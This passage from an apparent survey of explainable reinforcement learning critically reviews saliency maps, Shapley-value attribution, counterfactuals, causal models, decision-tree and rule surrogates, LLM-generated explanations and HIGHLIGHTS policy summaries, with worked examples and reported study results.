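| Piece removed | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −2, −6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, −3 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The method excludes the queen, as intended. Removing the knight or the pawn reduces the chosen move's share by about the same amount, but removing the pawn does so by making another move better, so the pawn scores half as much. This scoring is reasonable for explaining what makes the chosen move work. It is less helpful for explaining why the program did not play the third move, because in this example the pawn is the only reason.

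Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players. The players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from the blur method's formula. They solved 25% with maps from a third method, which measures only the fall in the chosen move's Q-value. The paper describes this third method as slightly better than no map, but its own figures contradict that. SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three expert players had marked as important. These results show that the maps highlight what matters in chess, but a map could do that without accurately showing how the program chose its move. SARFA also cannot highlight an empty square, because it has no piece to remove, and it tests each piece separately.

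Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested faithfulness more directly. They replaced an agent's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. This should greatly change a map that reflects what the agent learned. Maps from the blur method changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the action most directly. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

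In a second test, the researchers hid the whole screen and uncovered the most salient pixels first, to see how quickly the agent's output recovered. When the test hid pixels in black, SARFA was best in three of four games at finding the pixels that favoured the chosen action over others. When the test hid them with random noise, maps of random numbers beat every method in two games, until the researchers also changed how the methods themselves hid pixels. No method did well on every version of the test.

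### Testing the stories people tell about the maps

People can misinterpret a saliency map even when it is accurate. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and many people conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers support explanations like this. From 11 papers in a set of 90, they collected 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed a reason for the behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

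Blurring pixels cannot test a claim about tunnels, because it changes the picture without changing the game. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. If they move the bricks, the game draws a normal screen with the bricks in their new place. They also restated each claim as a falsifiable chain of reasoning, in which certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize something, and this produces a particular behaviour. They then trained agents on two games and made saliency maps for each test in three ways, by using gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

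The researchers first tested the Breakout tunnel. If the agent recognizes tunnels, the tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. When they slid the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel became more salient as it moved right and less salient as it moved left. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not reappear. The tunnel's saliency depended on its location, so it was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

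The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, possibly because the agent uses it to keep its place on a familiar route. The researchers tried holding the displayed score fixed, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, and replacing it with random numbers every few steps. All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers did the most damage. Yet the score's saliency followed almost the same course every time, and differences in saliency correlated only weakly with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not which changes to the score would ruin its play.

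The third test did not confirm a pattern people saw in videos, where Amidar's enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. That pattern would suggest that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency for the five enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away hardly changed their saliency.

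Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but don't explain it, because any hypothesis they suggest has to be tested in another way. The experiments covered two games and one type of agent, so they do not show that every such claim is wrong. But a careful viewer could easily have accepted the explanations about the tunnel and the nearby enemies, and both failed. The Pong explanation about a fixed series of moves may be correct, but it needs the same kind of test, such as playing the agent against a different opponent.

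### Dividing the credit between inputs

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that back each other up. Suppose a robot goes home if its gauge reads "low" or its clock reads four, and both are true. Hiding either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among the players of a game, avoid this. The inputs join one at a time, in every possible order, and each gets the average change it makes when it joins. With two inputs there are only two orders:

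$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(1)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(2)\big]$$

Here *v* is the result when the agent knows only the inputs in brackets, and ∅ means that it knows none.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a self-driving car at a junction. A signpost shows the direction (right) and distance (10 miles) to the car's destination, and the car turns right. If the car knew neither, it would turn right half the time.

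- **A car that follows only the arrow** turns right with probability 1 if it knows the direction and 0.5 if it knows only the distance. The direction gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the distance gets 0.
- **A car that can work from either fact** turns right with probability 1 if it knows at least one. Each fact gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

In both cases the credit adds up to 0.5, the full rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the credit adds up to the total change and that an input that never affects the result gets none.

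The proof does not settle what it means for an agent not to know something, and a trained policy needs a value for every input. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL, handles missing facts by averaging over the situations the agent actually encounters that match the known ones. In their example, a car passes only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles", so the distance alone reveals the direction. SVERL therefore gives the distance and the direction 0.25 each, even if the car's policy uses only the direction. As with the corridor lights that came on whenever the can-collecting robot went home, the distance matches the action perfectly but may have no part in producing it.

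The alternative is to fill in the missing facts independently, which gives the distance no credit because the policy doesn't read it. But this means asking what the car would do at a sign reading "left, 10 miles", which it never meets. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because the policy's output in an impossible situation may be meaningless. If those outputs are sensible, the second approach seems better for finding out which inputs the policy uses. Readers need to know which approach produced the numbers.

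SVERL's main contribution is to separate three things that earlier work often mixed up. An input can influence the agent's *behaviour*, meaning how likely it is to take an action. It can influence the *outcome*, meaning how much reward the agent will get, by changing what the agent does. Or it can influence a *prediction* of that reward, whether or not it changes what the agent does. In the signpost example, each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. From the first junction, the left and right roads are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Under SVERL's averaging method, the direction and the distance each get this much credit:

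| Sign | Behaviour (the turn it makes) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The first sign makes the car turn right, but it has no effect on the outcome, because the car would earn 8 points by either road. Someone who did not know which sign the car was at would predict 8.5 points, the average of 8 at the first and 9 at the second, so knowing that it is at the first lowers the prediction to 8. At the second sign, a car without information would earn 4 points on average (9 or −1 with equal probability). Knowing the sign adds 5 points, which are divided between the two facts.

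Explaining only an agent's value estimate can miss inputs that the agent needs to avoid losing. In a game of noughts and crosses between perfect players, every position leads to a draw, so no square influences the predicted result. But when the opponent has two in a row, an explanation of the outcome gives those two squares the most credit, because the agent would lose if it did not see them. Saliency maps have the same weakness. In Huber and colleagues' examples, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going but not necessarily to the next move.

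Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations to test. For larger problems, researchers have to estimate them from samples.

### The smallest change that would alter the action

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. It can show the car's owner what would have made the car turn left, which credit scores don't. The method in *STACHE* requires someone to describe each situation as a list of facts, such as a taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Changing a number by one or replacing one category with another counts as one step.

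The search starts from the real situation and queries the policy about every situation one step away. It continues outwards from situations where the action is the same, and records those where the action differs without searching past them. The connected situations with the same action form the *robustness region*, and the nearest recorded situations are the *minimal counterfactuals*. The search cannot miss a nearer counterfactual, because any path to it would first cross a recorded situation that was even nearer.

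When a fully trained taxi agent reached its passenger and chose to pick the passenger up, the region contained only three situations, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger one step changed the action. When the same agent was driving south to reach a passenger, the region contained 125 situations. A half-trained agent in the same place wrongly drove north, and its region contained just one. A small region is therefore a good sign for a pickup but a bad sign for ordinary driving, so interpreting its size requires an understanding of the task.

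The search takes longer as the region grows, and a shortened version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals. The results also depend on how the situation is described. If the facts are raw pixels, the smallest change may mean nothing to a person. Some situations in the region could never occur in the game, and training may have given the policy no reason to act sensibly in them.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four methods for finding counterfactuals in larger problems. One trains a neural network to turn a situation into a similar one where the agent would act differently. The other three, variants of a method called RACCER, search through sequences of actions and prioritize situations that the agent could reach in a few steps, with high certainty and by a path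 its policy would be likely to take. One variant looks for future changes that would lead to a different decision, and another looks for what would have had to be different in the past.

Gajcin and colleagues compared the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated bike-sharing scheme, using 100 situations described by 38 facts each. All four methods found a counterfactual 99% of the time. The neural network took about 16 hours to train and then less than a millisecond per explanation, while the searches needed no training but took between 35 seconds and three minutes per explanation. All the situations the searches produced were physically possible, but only 82% of the network's were. An impossible situation might have more bikes at a station than it can hold. Gajcin and colleagues call physical possibility "plausibility", a different sense of the word from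 Jacovi and Goldberg's.

Even the best method's counterfactuals changed 31% of the facts on average, or about 12 of the 38, and the neural network's changed about 26. With so many differences, it is hard to see which one altered the decision. The researchers also accepted any change of action, which could include moving seven bicycles instead of eight. They did not test the explanations on people, and they list this as a limitation.

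### Showing people the world the agent expected

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the situation will change after each action, and use it to practise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, to predict what the situation was before an action. If a user wanted the agent to take a different action, the forward model predicts its result, and the reverse model generates an image of a situation that could have come before it. The user sees this as the situation in which the agent would have done what they wanted.

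The researchers tested the images on 70 people recruited online. Participants watched a simulated robot try to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, so that they could not guess the recipe from common sense. The researchers had trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, to make it easy to confuse, and had then moved, blocked or removed an object. For each of four failures, the 33 people in the control group saw a video and four snapshots. The other 37 saw the same material with a generated image beside each snapshot. Everyone then chose the object responsible from one list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of getting both right.

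People who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the control group. They did better in all four scenarios, although only 27% of them noticed that an object the recipe did not need had been removed, compared with 3% of the control group. They also reported less mental effort and took about the same time.

This is good evidence that the images help people find out what has changed, but weaker evidence that they explain the policy. The robot had been trained in only one version of the kitchen, so the generated images probably resembled that version, and participants could find the answer by spotting the difference. The reverse model also doesn't use the policy. It learns which situations came before an action during training. A simple test of faithfulness would be to put the agent in the generated situations and see whether it takes the action the user wanted,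 but Singh and colleagues don't report doing this. Participants who saw the images also reported more trust, which is not clearly a benefit because the robot had just failed four times.

### Causal models of an agent's choices

A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on its direct causes. Its *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Researchers can use the model to work out how changing one variable would affect the others.

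*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses causal models to give *contrastive explanations* of single actions, which answer "why this action instead of that one?" For the can-collecting robot, the causal graph might have arrows from recharging to battery level, from battery level to searching, and from searching to cans. The explanation would be that the robot went home to recharge instead of waiting because a full battery lets it search, and searching finds more cans.

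As *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out, someone has to supply this graph in advance, so the explanation assumes that the graph is right and complete. The graph also describes how the task works, not what the network computes. If the robot uses the clock to decide when to go home, as in the earlier example, an explanation based on a graph without a clock will still give the battery as the reason.

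The 2025 method does not need a hand-drawn graph of the task. It learns a much simpler causal model from experiments, and it explains why a policy generally succeeds or fails instead of why it took one action. The researchers let a trained agent choose each action, add a small random shift before the action takes effect, and record everything that follows. They then look for a way to reduce all the states and actions in a run to one number, *Z*, which accounts for changes in the total reward, *Y*. A good reduction should satisfy

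$$\tau_{\#}\big[P^{(i)}_{\text{detailed}}\big]\approx P^{(\omega(i))}_{\text{simple}}$$

The left side applies the shifts *i* to the real agent, then uses the map τ to reduce the resulting runs to *Z* and *Y*. The right side first uses the map ω to reduce the shifts to a single change in *Z*, then applies that change to the simple model. If the two sides match, the simple model responds to interference in the same way as the real agent. *Z* is the sum of separate contributions from each variable at each moment, so the researchers can chart which positions and movements, at which times, go with high or low reward.

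The method assumes that the simple model's causal graph has one cause and one effect, and that the reward rises or falls in proportion to *Z*. The researchers prove that, for a certain class of systems, an exact reduction is unique apart from its scale and starting point. But an exact reduction may not exist, and the proof does not cover approximate ones.

Researchers used the charts to find faults that they could then confirm. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is the same in both directions. Another received lower rewards because it let the pendulum tip over in one direction near the top, and the chart correctly indicated that turning it the other way would help. A simulated table-tennis robot received low rewards when it swung its arm forward too early. It also had trouble with balls that bounced near the net or towards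 the outside edge of the table, and the positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

The pendulum finding has stronger support than the table-tennis one. The researchers shifted only the actions, so they tested experimentally how turning the pendulum differently affects the reward, but they did not control where the table-tennis balls went. The finding that the policy struggles with certain balls comes from comparing runs that happened to differ. Because each shift comes after the policy has chosen its action, the model describes how the policy and the environment together produce a reward. An engineer can learn from it that the pendulum policy is worse in one direction, but would have to look inside the network to find out why.

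## Rewriting a policy as rules or a decision tree

A surrogate model is meant to reproduce the whole policy in a form people can read, whereas a heat map or a counterfactual explains a single decision. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. For the can-collecting robot, the first question might be "Is the battery low?" A tree gives an action for any situation, so researchers can let it control the agent and check how closely it follows the original policy.

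### How VIPER builds a tree

Plain imitation, which means recording what a trained policy does and fitting a tree to its choices, often fails because a good policy visits only the situations that good decisions lead to. If a robot always drives down the middle of a corridor, its recordings contain no example of steering away from a wall. A robot controlled by a tree fitted to those recordings will eventually drift to one side, where the tree has no examples to copy, so it will probably make another mistake and drift further.

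A decision tree with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step makes an average of one wrong move in a 100-step run if it always recovers at once. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of 37 of those steps off course.

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

1. Run the trained policy and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
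2. Draw a sample of these examples that favours states where a mistake would be costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
4. Label each of these states with the action the original policy would have chosen there.
5. Add the new examples to the old ones, draw a new sample in the same way, and fit a new tree.
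6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, and keep the tree that performs best.

Steps 3 and 4 come from DAgger, an imitation algorithm from 2011. In the corridor, they supply the missing examples, because the tree drifts towards the wall and the original policy provides the actions that steer back.

The weighting is VIPER's own addition. The weight of a state is the gap between the best and worst Q-values there:

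$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

For the can-collecting robot at γ = 0.9, the gap is 1.12 on low charge (12.41 for recharging, 11.29 for searching) but only 0.38 on high charge (13.79 for searching, 13.41 for waiting). VIPER would therefore pick a recorded low-charge state about three times as often as a high-charge one. A small tree has only a few splits, and the weights make those splits more likely to go to decisions that matter. But errors in the Q-values carry over into the weights, so if the agent underestimates a danger, VIPER will give it too little weight.

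### What a fidelity score leaves out

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, which Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write as

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

Here π is the original policy, π̂ is the surrogate and *S* is the set of test states. The bold **1** equals 1 when the two choose the same action and 0 otherwise, so *F* is the share of states in which they agree.

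A surrogate with 95% fidelity is unlikely to match the policy throughout a long run, because each step is another chance to disagree. If disagreements are independent, the probability of matching for 100 steps is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. At 99% fidelity, it is about 37%. These figures are only a rough guide because real disagreements are not independent, since one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow.

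Rare dangerous states barely affect a tree's fidelity score. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, a tree that makes the wrong choice in every dangerous state can still have a fidelity of 99.9%. The score also drops for some harmless disagreements, such as taking a different but equally good route.

Test states taken entirely from the policy's own runs leave out the states that only the surrogate would reach. A tree made by plain imitation could therefore do very well on such a test and still fail when it takes control.

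### Trees for Atari games

Qian and Zhao's method extends SILVER, an earlier technique for agents with only two possible actions. A neural network first reduces the game screen to 16 numerical features. They use Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to the policy's choice in each state. They then group states with similar contributions into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, they find the recorded state most nearly equidistant from the two centres and record the action the policy takes there. Finally, they fit a tree or another simple model to these states and actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so they fit the tree to just 36 examples.

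A surrogate can match most of a policy's choices and still play badly, or play well despite matching far fewer. In Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate matched its agent's choices in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. In another game, RoadRunner, a tree outperformed its agent while matching only 54.7% of its choices.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the clusters and trained their surrogates on every state the policy visited in 1,000 runs. They compared decision trees with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the largest. For two Atari agents in each game, the trees earned between 98.9% and 102.7% of the agent's *return*, its total reward in a run. (A third agent took the same action in every state, so a tree with no questions at all could imitate it perfectly.)

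The trees did worse at landing a simulated spacecraft, where they earned between 45.6% and 81.8% of the original policy's return. For one of the landing agents, the tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. ReShap doesn't use DAgger's relabelling, so its trees aren't trained on states that they reach but the original policy doesn't, which may explain part of the shortfall.

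Qian and colleagues conclude that surrogates should be judged mainly by return and secondarily by fidelity. This makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network, but fidelity matters more if the network stays in control and the surrogate only explains it. A surrogate that earns twice the agent's return must be behaving differently from the agent, so its rules are a poor guide to the agent's mistakes.

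These trees are also hard to interpret. The 16 features have no names, so the first question in one Ms. Pac-Man tree is whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The ReShap paper shows its trees only to a depth of three questions to keep them legible, but fidelity and return were measured on the full trees.

### Can people follow the tree?

Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 people who had some training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw a Ms. Pac-Man state and the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded how long participants took and how often their answers matched the tree's choice. After four of these trials, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

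A participant could get every answer right by comparing a few numbers. In the paper's worked example, Feature 12 is 8,493.874, which is below the threshold of 14,173.283, and two more comparisons lead to action 7. The participant doesn't need to know where the ghosts are or which way action 7 moves the player. High accuracy would therefore show that people can read a small tree, but not that they understand the original policy.

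To test that, the researchers would have to score the answers against the policy's own choices. Someone who reads the tree perfectly will predict the policy only as well as the tree does. If the tree has 80% fidelity, that person will be wrong about the policy in 20% of states and won't know which ones. The trust ratings have the same limitation, because they concern the tree.

Qian and colleagues report a similar study with 50 people, but its questions don't seem to match the ReShap tree. The four questions give values for Features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which fit the earlier paper's tree. The ReShap tree first tests whether Feature 13 is at most 0.81. The results therefore probably apply to the earlier tree.

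### Equations and logical rules

Fidelity doesn't work well for an agent that chooses an exact amount of force, because a surrogate will almost never choose the same number. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) builds surrogates for such agents and reports the surrogates' return and size instead. The method divides the possible states into regions by assigning each state to its nearest reference point. In each region, a simple equation gives the action. The method starts with one region and adds more where the equation's actions score poorly on the agent's Q-values.

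In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One version of the surrogate needed only three equations. In the region where the car starts, the force is

$$F=-1.846\,x+39.945\,v-1.567$$

where *x* is position and *v* is velocity, with positive numbers to the right. When the car is standing still at *x* = −0.5, the force is −0.64, a push to the left. When it rolls back through the same point at a velocity of 0.03, the force is +0.55, a push to the right. So the equation shows how the agent builds up momentum by pushing in the direction the car is already moving. Further up the right-hand slope, the surrogate simply pushes right all the time.

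This works less well for harder tasks. The table gives averages over 20 runs, and the last column is for a version that adds new regions at random.

| Task | Agent's return | Surrogate's return | Regions | Regions if added at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, avoiding a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Drive out of a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Land a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
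| Walk on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

Using Q-values to place the regions greatly reduces their number. The random version earned about the same return, except in the walking task, where it did worse. However, the method looks for states where the surrogate's action has a low Q-value, rather than a much lower Q-value than the policy's own action. It may therefore add regions where the agent would do badly whatever action it took. The walker's surrogate also lost more than a quarter of the return, and 117 regions defined by 24 variables would be hard for anyone to understand. Deproost and colleagues themselves doubt that the borders between regions give people any insight.

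Logical rules can be much easier to read, because people choose the vocabulary. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, researchers first define terms such as "good shelf" and "north" and translate recorded states into them. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the agent's choices. For one of two robots in a simulated warehouse, the program found that the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

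The *activation rate* is how often the rules recommend an action when the agent takes it. For the warehouse robots, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules sound sensible, but they don't account for most of what the robots did. The policy may depend on things the rules' vocabulary cannot express.

The activation rate can also make rules look better than they are. Rules lose no points for also recommending other actions, so a set that always recommended every action would score 100%. The search for rules discourages this, but it would not show up in the score. The rate is more useful for comparing parts of a policy. For a car crossing an intersection, the rules for speeding up and slowing down had higher activation rates than the rule for keeping a constant speed, probably because the car kept its speed in many different situations. An overseer would know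 to rely less on that rule.

Even short rules are easy to misread. The paper describes one rule as making a robot load a shelf when the robot is one cell below it, but the printed rule requires a distance of zero.

### Turning a path through the tree into prose

Most people would prefer a sentence to a list of thresholds. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger to build a decision tree. To explain an action, they take the questions and answers that lead to it and turn them into text with a template. A language model then writes the explanation from this text, a description of the task and some example explanations. The paper describes the method as needing only observations of the agent's behaviour, but DAgger also requires the policy's actions in states the tree reaches, so someone must be able to query the policy.

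The decision path can help when an action has several possible explanations. In a simulated disaster site, a robot that clears rubble might go east to explore a room or to reach some rubble. If the decision path contains only conditions about unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the robot is exploring.

An expert checked GPT-4's explanations for 20 states of each type. When an exploring robot's move was ambiguous like this, explanations based on the path identified its strategy 90% of the time, while explanations based on samples of its behaviour never did. But the path-based explanations named its specific goal only 35% of the time. For robots that prioritized rescue and were pursuing a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action less accurately with the path (40% correct) than with the samples (75%).

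In these tests, the robots followed hand-written rules, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the actual reasons for the robot's behavior. A tree can probably copy hand-written rules more easily than it can copy a neural network, so the method may work less well on learned agents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations in a user study. Participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately when they had the explanations. They found the explanations as helpful for this as a human expert's, and preferred them to the baseline methods' explanations. This is better evidence than the Ms. Pac-Man study provides, because participants had to predict the agent's actions rather than the tree's.

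However, language models sometimes add invented details to their explanations, such as rubble that isn't there, and participants struggled to notice them. Basing the explanations on tree paths significantly reduced the amount of invented content compared with other ways of describing the agent's behaviour, but overseers shouldn't count on readers to catch the rest. Showing the path next to the prose would help people check one against the other. It would not reveal cases where the tree misrepresents the policy, or where it matches the policy's actions for the wrong reason.

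A language model can also misinterpret a correct path when it puts the path into prose. Qian and colleagues used one to explain a decision in Ms. Pac-Man, and it wrote that the agent saw the state as a "high-certainty scenario". It based this on the policy having chosen the same action in 99.7% of the recorded states at the end of that path. The policy was therefore consistent across similar states, but it may not have been certain in any of them.

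### Policies that are readable from the start

These gaps between explanation and policy don't arise if the policy is itself a tree or a short program. Some methods train a tree directly by reinforcement learning. Another option is to extract a tree with VIPER and use it in place of the network. The tree then has to be good and safe enough to use, but it no longer has to match the network. Software can sometimes prove properties of the tree, which was a main aim of VIPER. A small tree or set of equations can also run on cheap hardware that can't run a neural network.

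The main drawback is often worse performance, as the landing and walking tasks show. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neural networks often do better because they are easier to train, so simple models may still be able to represent good policies. If they are right, training a network and then converting it could produce a better tree than training a tree directly.

The other drawback is that policies become unreadable as they grow. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings. A person can follow any one path, but can't realistically check them all. Designers can make the tree smaller by using more complicated questions, such as whether a weighted sum of several inputs exceeds a threshold, but each question is then harder to understand. The inputs also need to be meaningful. If a neural network turns the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, the policy remains opaque even when the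 tree is short. Deproost and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier system that had a simple equation for each region of the state space but used a neural network to assign states to regions.

A readable policy shows how the agent chooses, but not why its choices are good. To judge whether "search when high, recharge when low" is a good rule, the can-collecting robot's owner would still need to know the reward function and what is likely to happen next.

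## Showing people selected behaviour, and measuring what they learn

When a policy is too large to read, people can watch the agent act instead. A recording accurately shows what the agent did, and viewers need no training to follow it. But recordings can be too long to watch in full. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and someone who stops watching after ten minutes will not know how the car responds when a pedestrian steps into the road. Researchers therefore choose a few short clips to represent the whole policy, called a *policy summary*.

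People who watch clips have to infer why the agent acted as it did, and they can get this wrong, as the researchers who first watched the Pong agent apparently did. The choice of clips therefore matters, and someone has to test what viewers conclude from them.

### Choosing the moments that matter

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chooses clips by how much depends on the agent's next action. It scores each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, the same measure that VIPER uses to weight its training examples. For a car driving home, the gap is small at a junction where both roads take about the same time, and large at a motorway exit where missing the turn means a long detour.

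The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent 50 times, calculates this score at every step and keeps five clips. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, the program replaces that clip with one of the new state. Each clip lasts 40 steps, ten of which come after the key state, so viewers see how the situation arose and what happened next. After adding a clip, the program waits 50 steps before it checks another state, which prevents overlaps.

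The five highest-scoring moments may all look alike. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant compares each new state's score with that of the clip it most resembles, instead of with the lowest-scoring clip. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man summary has two clips of narrow escapes from ghosts, which score 9 and 8, and one of a power pellet, which scores 3. A third escape scores 8.5 and most resembles the one that scored 8. The basic program would drop the power pellet and show three escapes. The variant replaces the escape that scored 8 and keeps the power pellet.

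Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, but the clips hid the score. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. Clips from the start were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people expected it to get caught.

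In a second experiment with 48 people, the diversity variant did better than the basic program in the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training. Participants often mentioned that the weaker agent's summary included a clip of Pac-Man being eaten.

Those agents computed their Q-values from seven hand-made features. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks that played from the screen. Their 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of randomly chosen moments, with or without overlaid saliency maps. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. When the clips had no saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no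 significant difference, and most participants did not mention them when explaining their answers.

This result affects how we should interpret studies of other methods. Anyone who tests saliency maps or reward bars has to choose which states to show them for, and that choice may influence what people learn as much as the explanation does.

### Dangers the agent has not learned about

The importance score comes from the agent's own Q-values, so a summary can leave out an important situation when those values are wrong. Suppose the can-collecting robot trained on a floor without stairs and now works beside an open stairwell. At the edge, its Q-values might be 12.1 for rolling forward and 12.0 for turning back. The score is 0.1, while an ordinary decision on low battery scores 1.12. The summary will fill up with sensible trips to the charger, and the owner won't see the robot approach the stairs.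 The diversity variant doesn't reliably fix this, because a clip of the stairs would still have to outscore the clip it most resembled.

Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem and expect it to be worst for low-quality agents, which most need inspection. They suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if at least one had learned to avoid the stairs.

The score can also pick moments that teach people little. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to a small version of Pac-Man and finds that the "important" states are right beside food, since eating it is worth much more than walking away, but people need no guidance there. In a game with many possible actions, the worst one may be something no competent agent would consider, so Huber and colleagues replaced the worst Q-value with the second-best. A state then counts as important only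 if the agent's choice is clearly better than its next-best option.

Choosing the highest-scoring moments also tends to show the agent doing well. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance, and looks for other kinds of moment so that people can understand the agent's limitations. HIGHLIGHTS remains a common baseline, including in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarizes policies in text.

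### Teaching a policy through demonstrations

Some robotics researchers choose demonstrations the way teachers usually choose examples, according to what the learner doesn't yet know. They assume that people watching a robot will try to infer its reward function (*inverse reinforcement learning*), so they look for demonstrations that rule out as many wrong guesses as possible.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, uses a robot taxi that loses 1 point for every step and some further amount for every patch of mud it crosses. If the taxi takes the best route, no other route can earn more, which gives the viewer an inequality:

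$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mu_{\text{shown}}-\mu_{\text{other}})\ge 0$$

Here **w** lists the reward for each feature of the task, and μ counts how often a route meets each feature. Suppose the taxi takes six steps to avoid one patch of mud that it could have crossed in four. If *m* is the reward for crossing mud, then

$$m(0-1)+(-1)(6-4)\ge 0,\quad\text{so}\quad m\le -2$$

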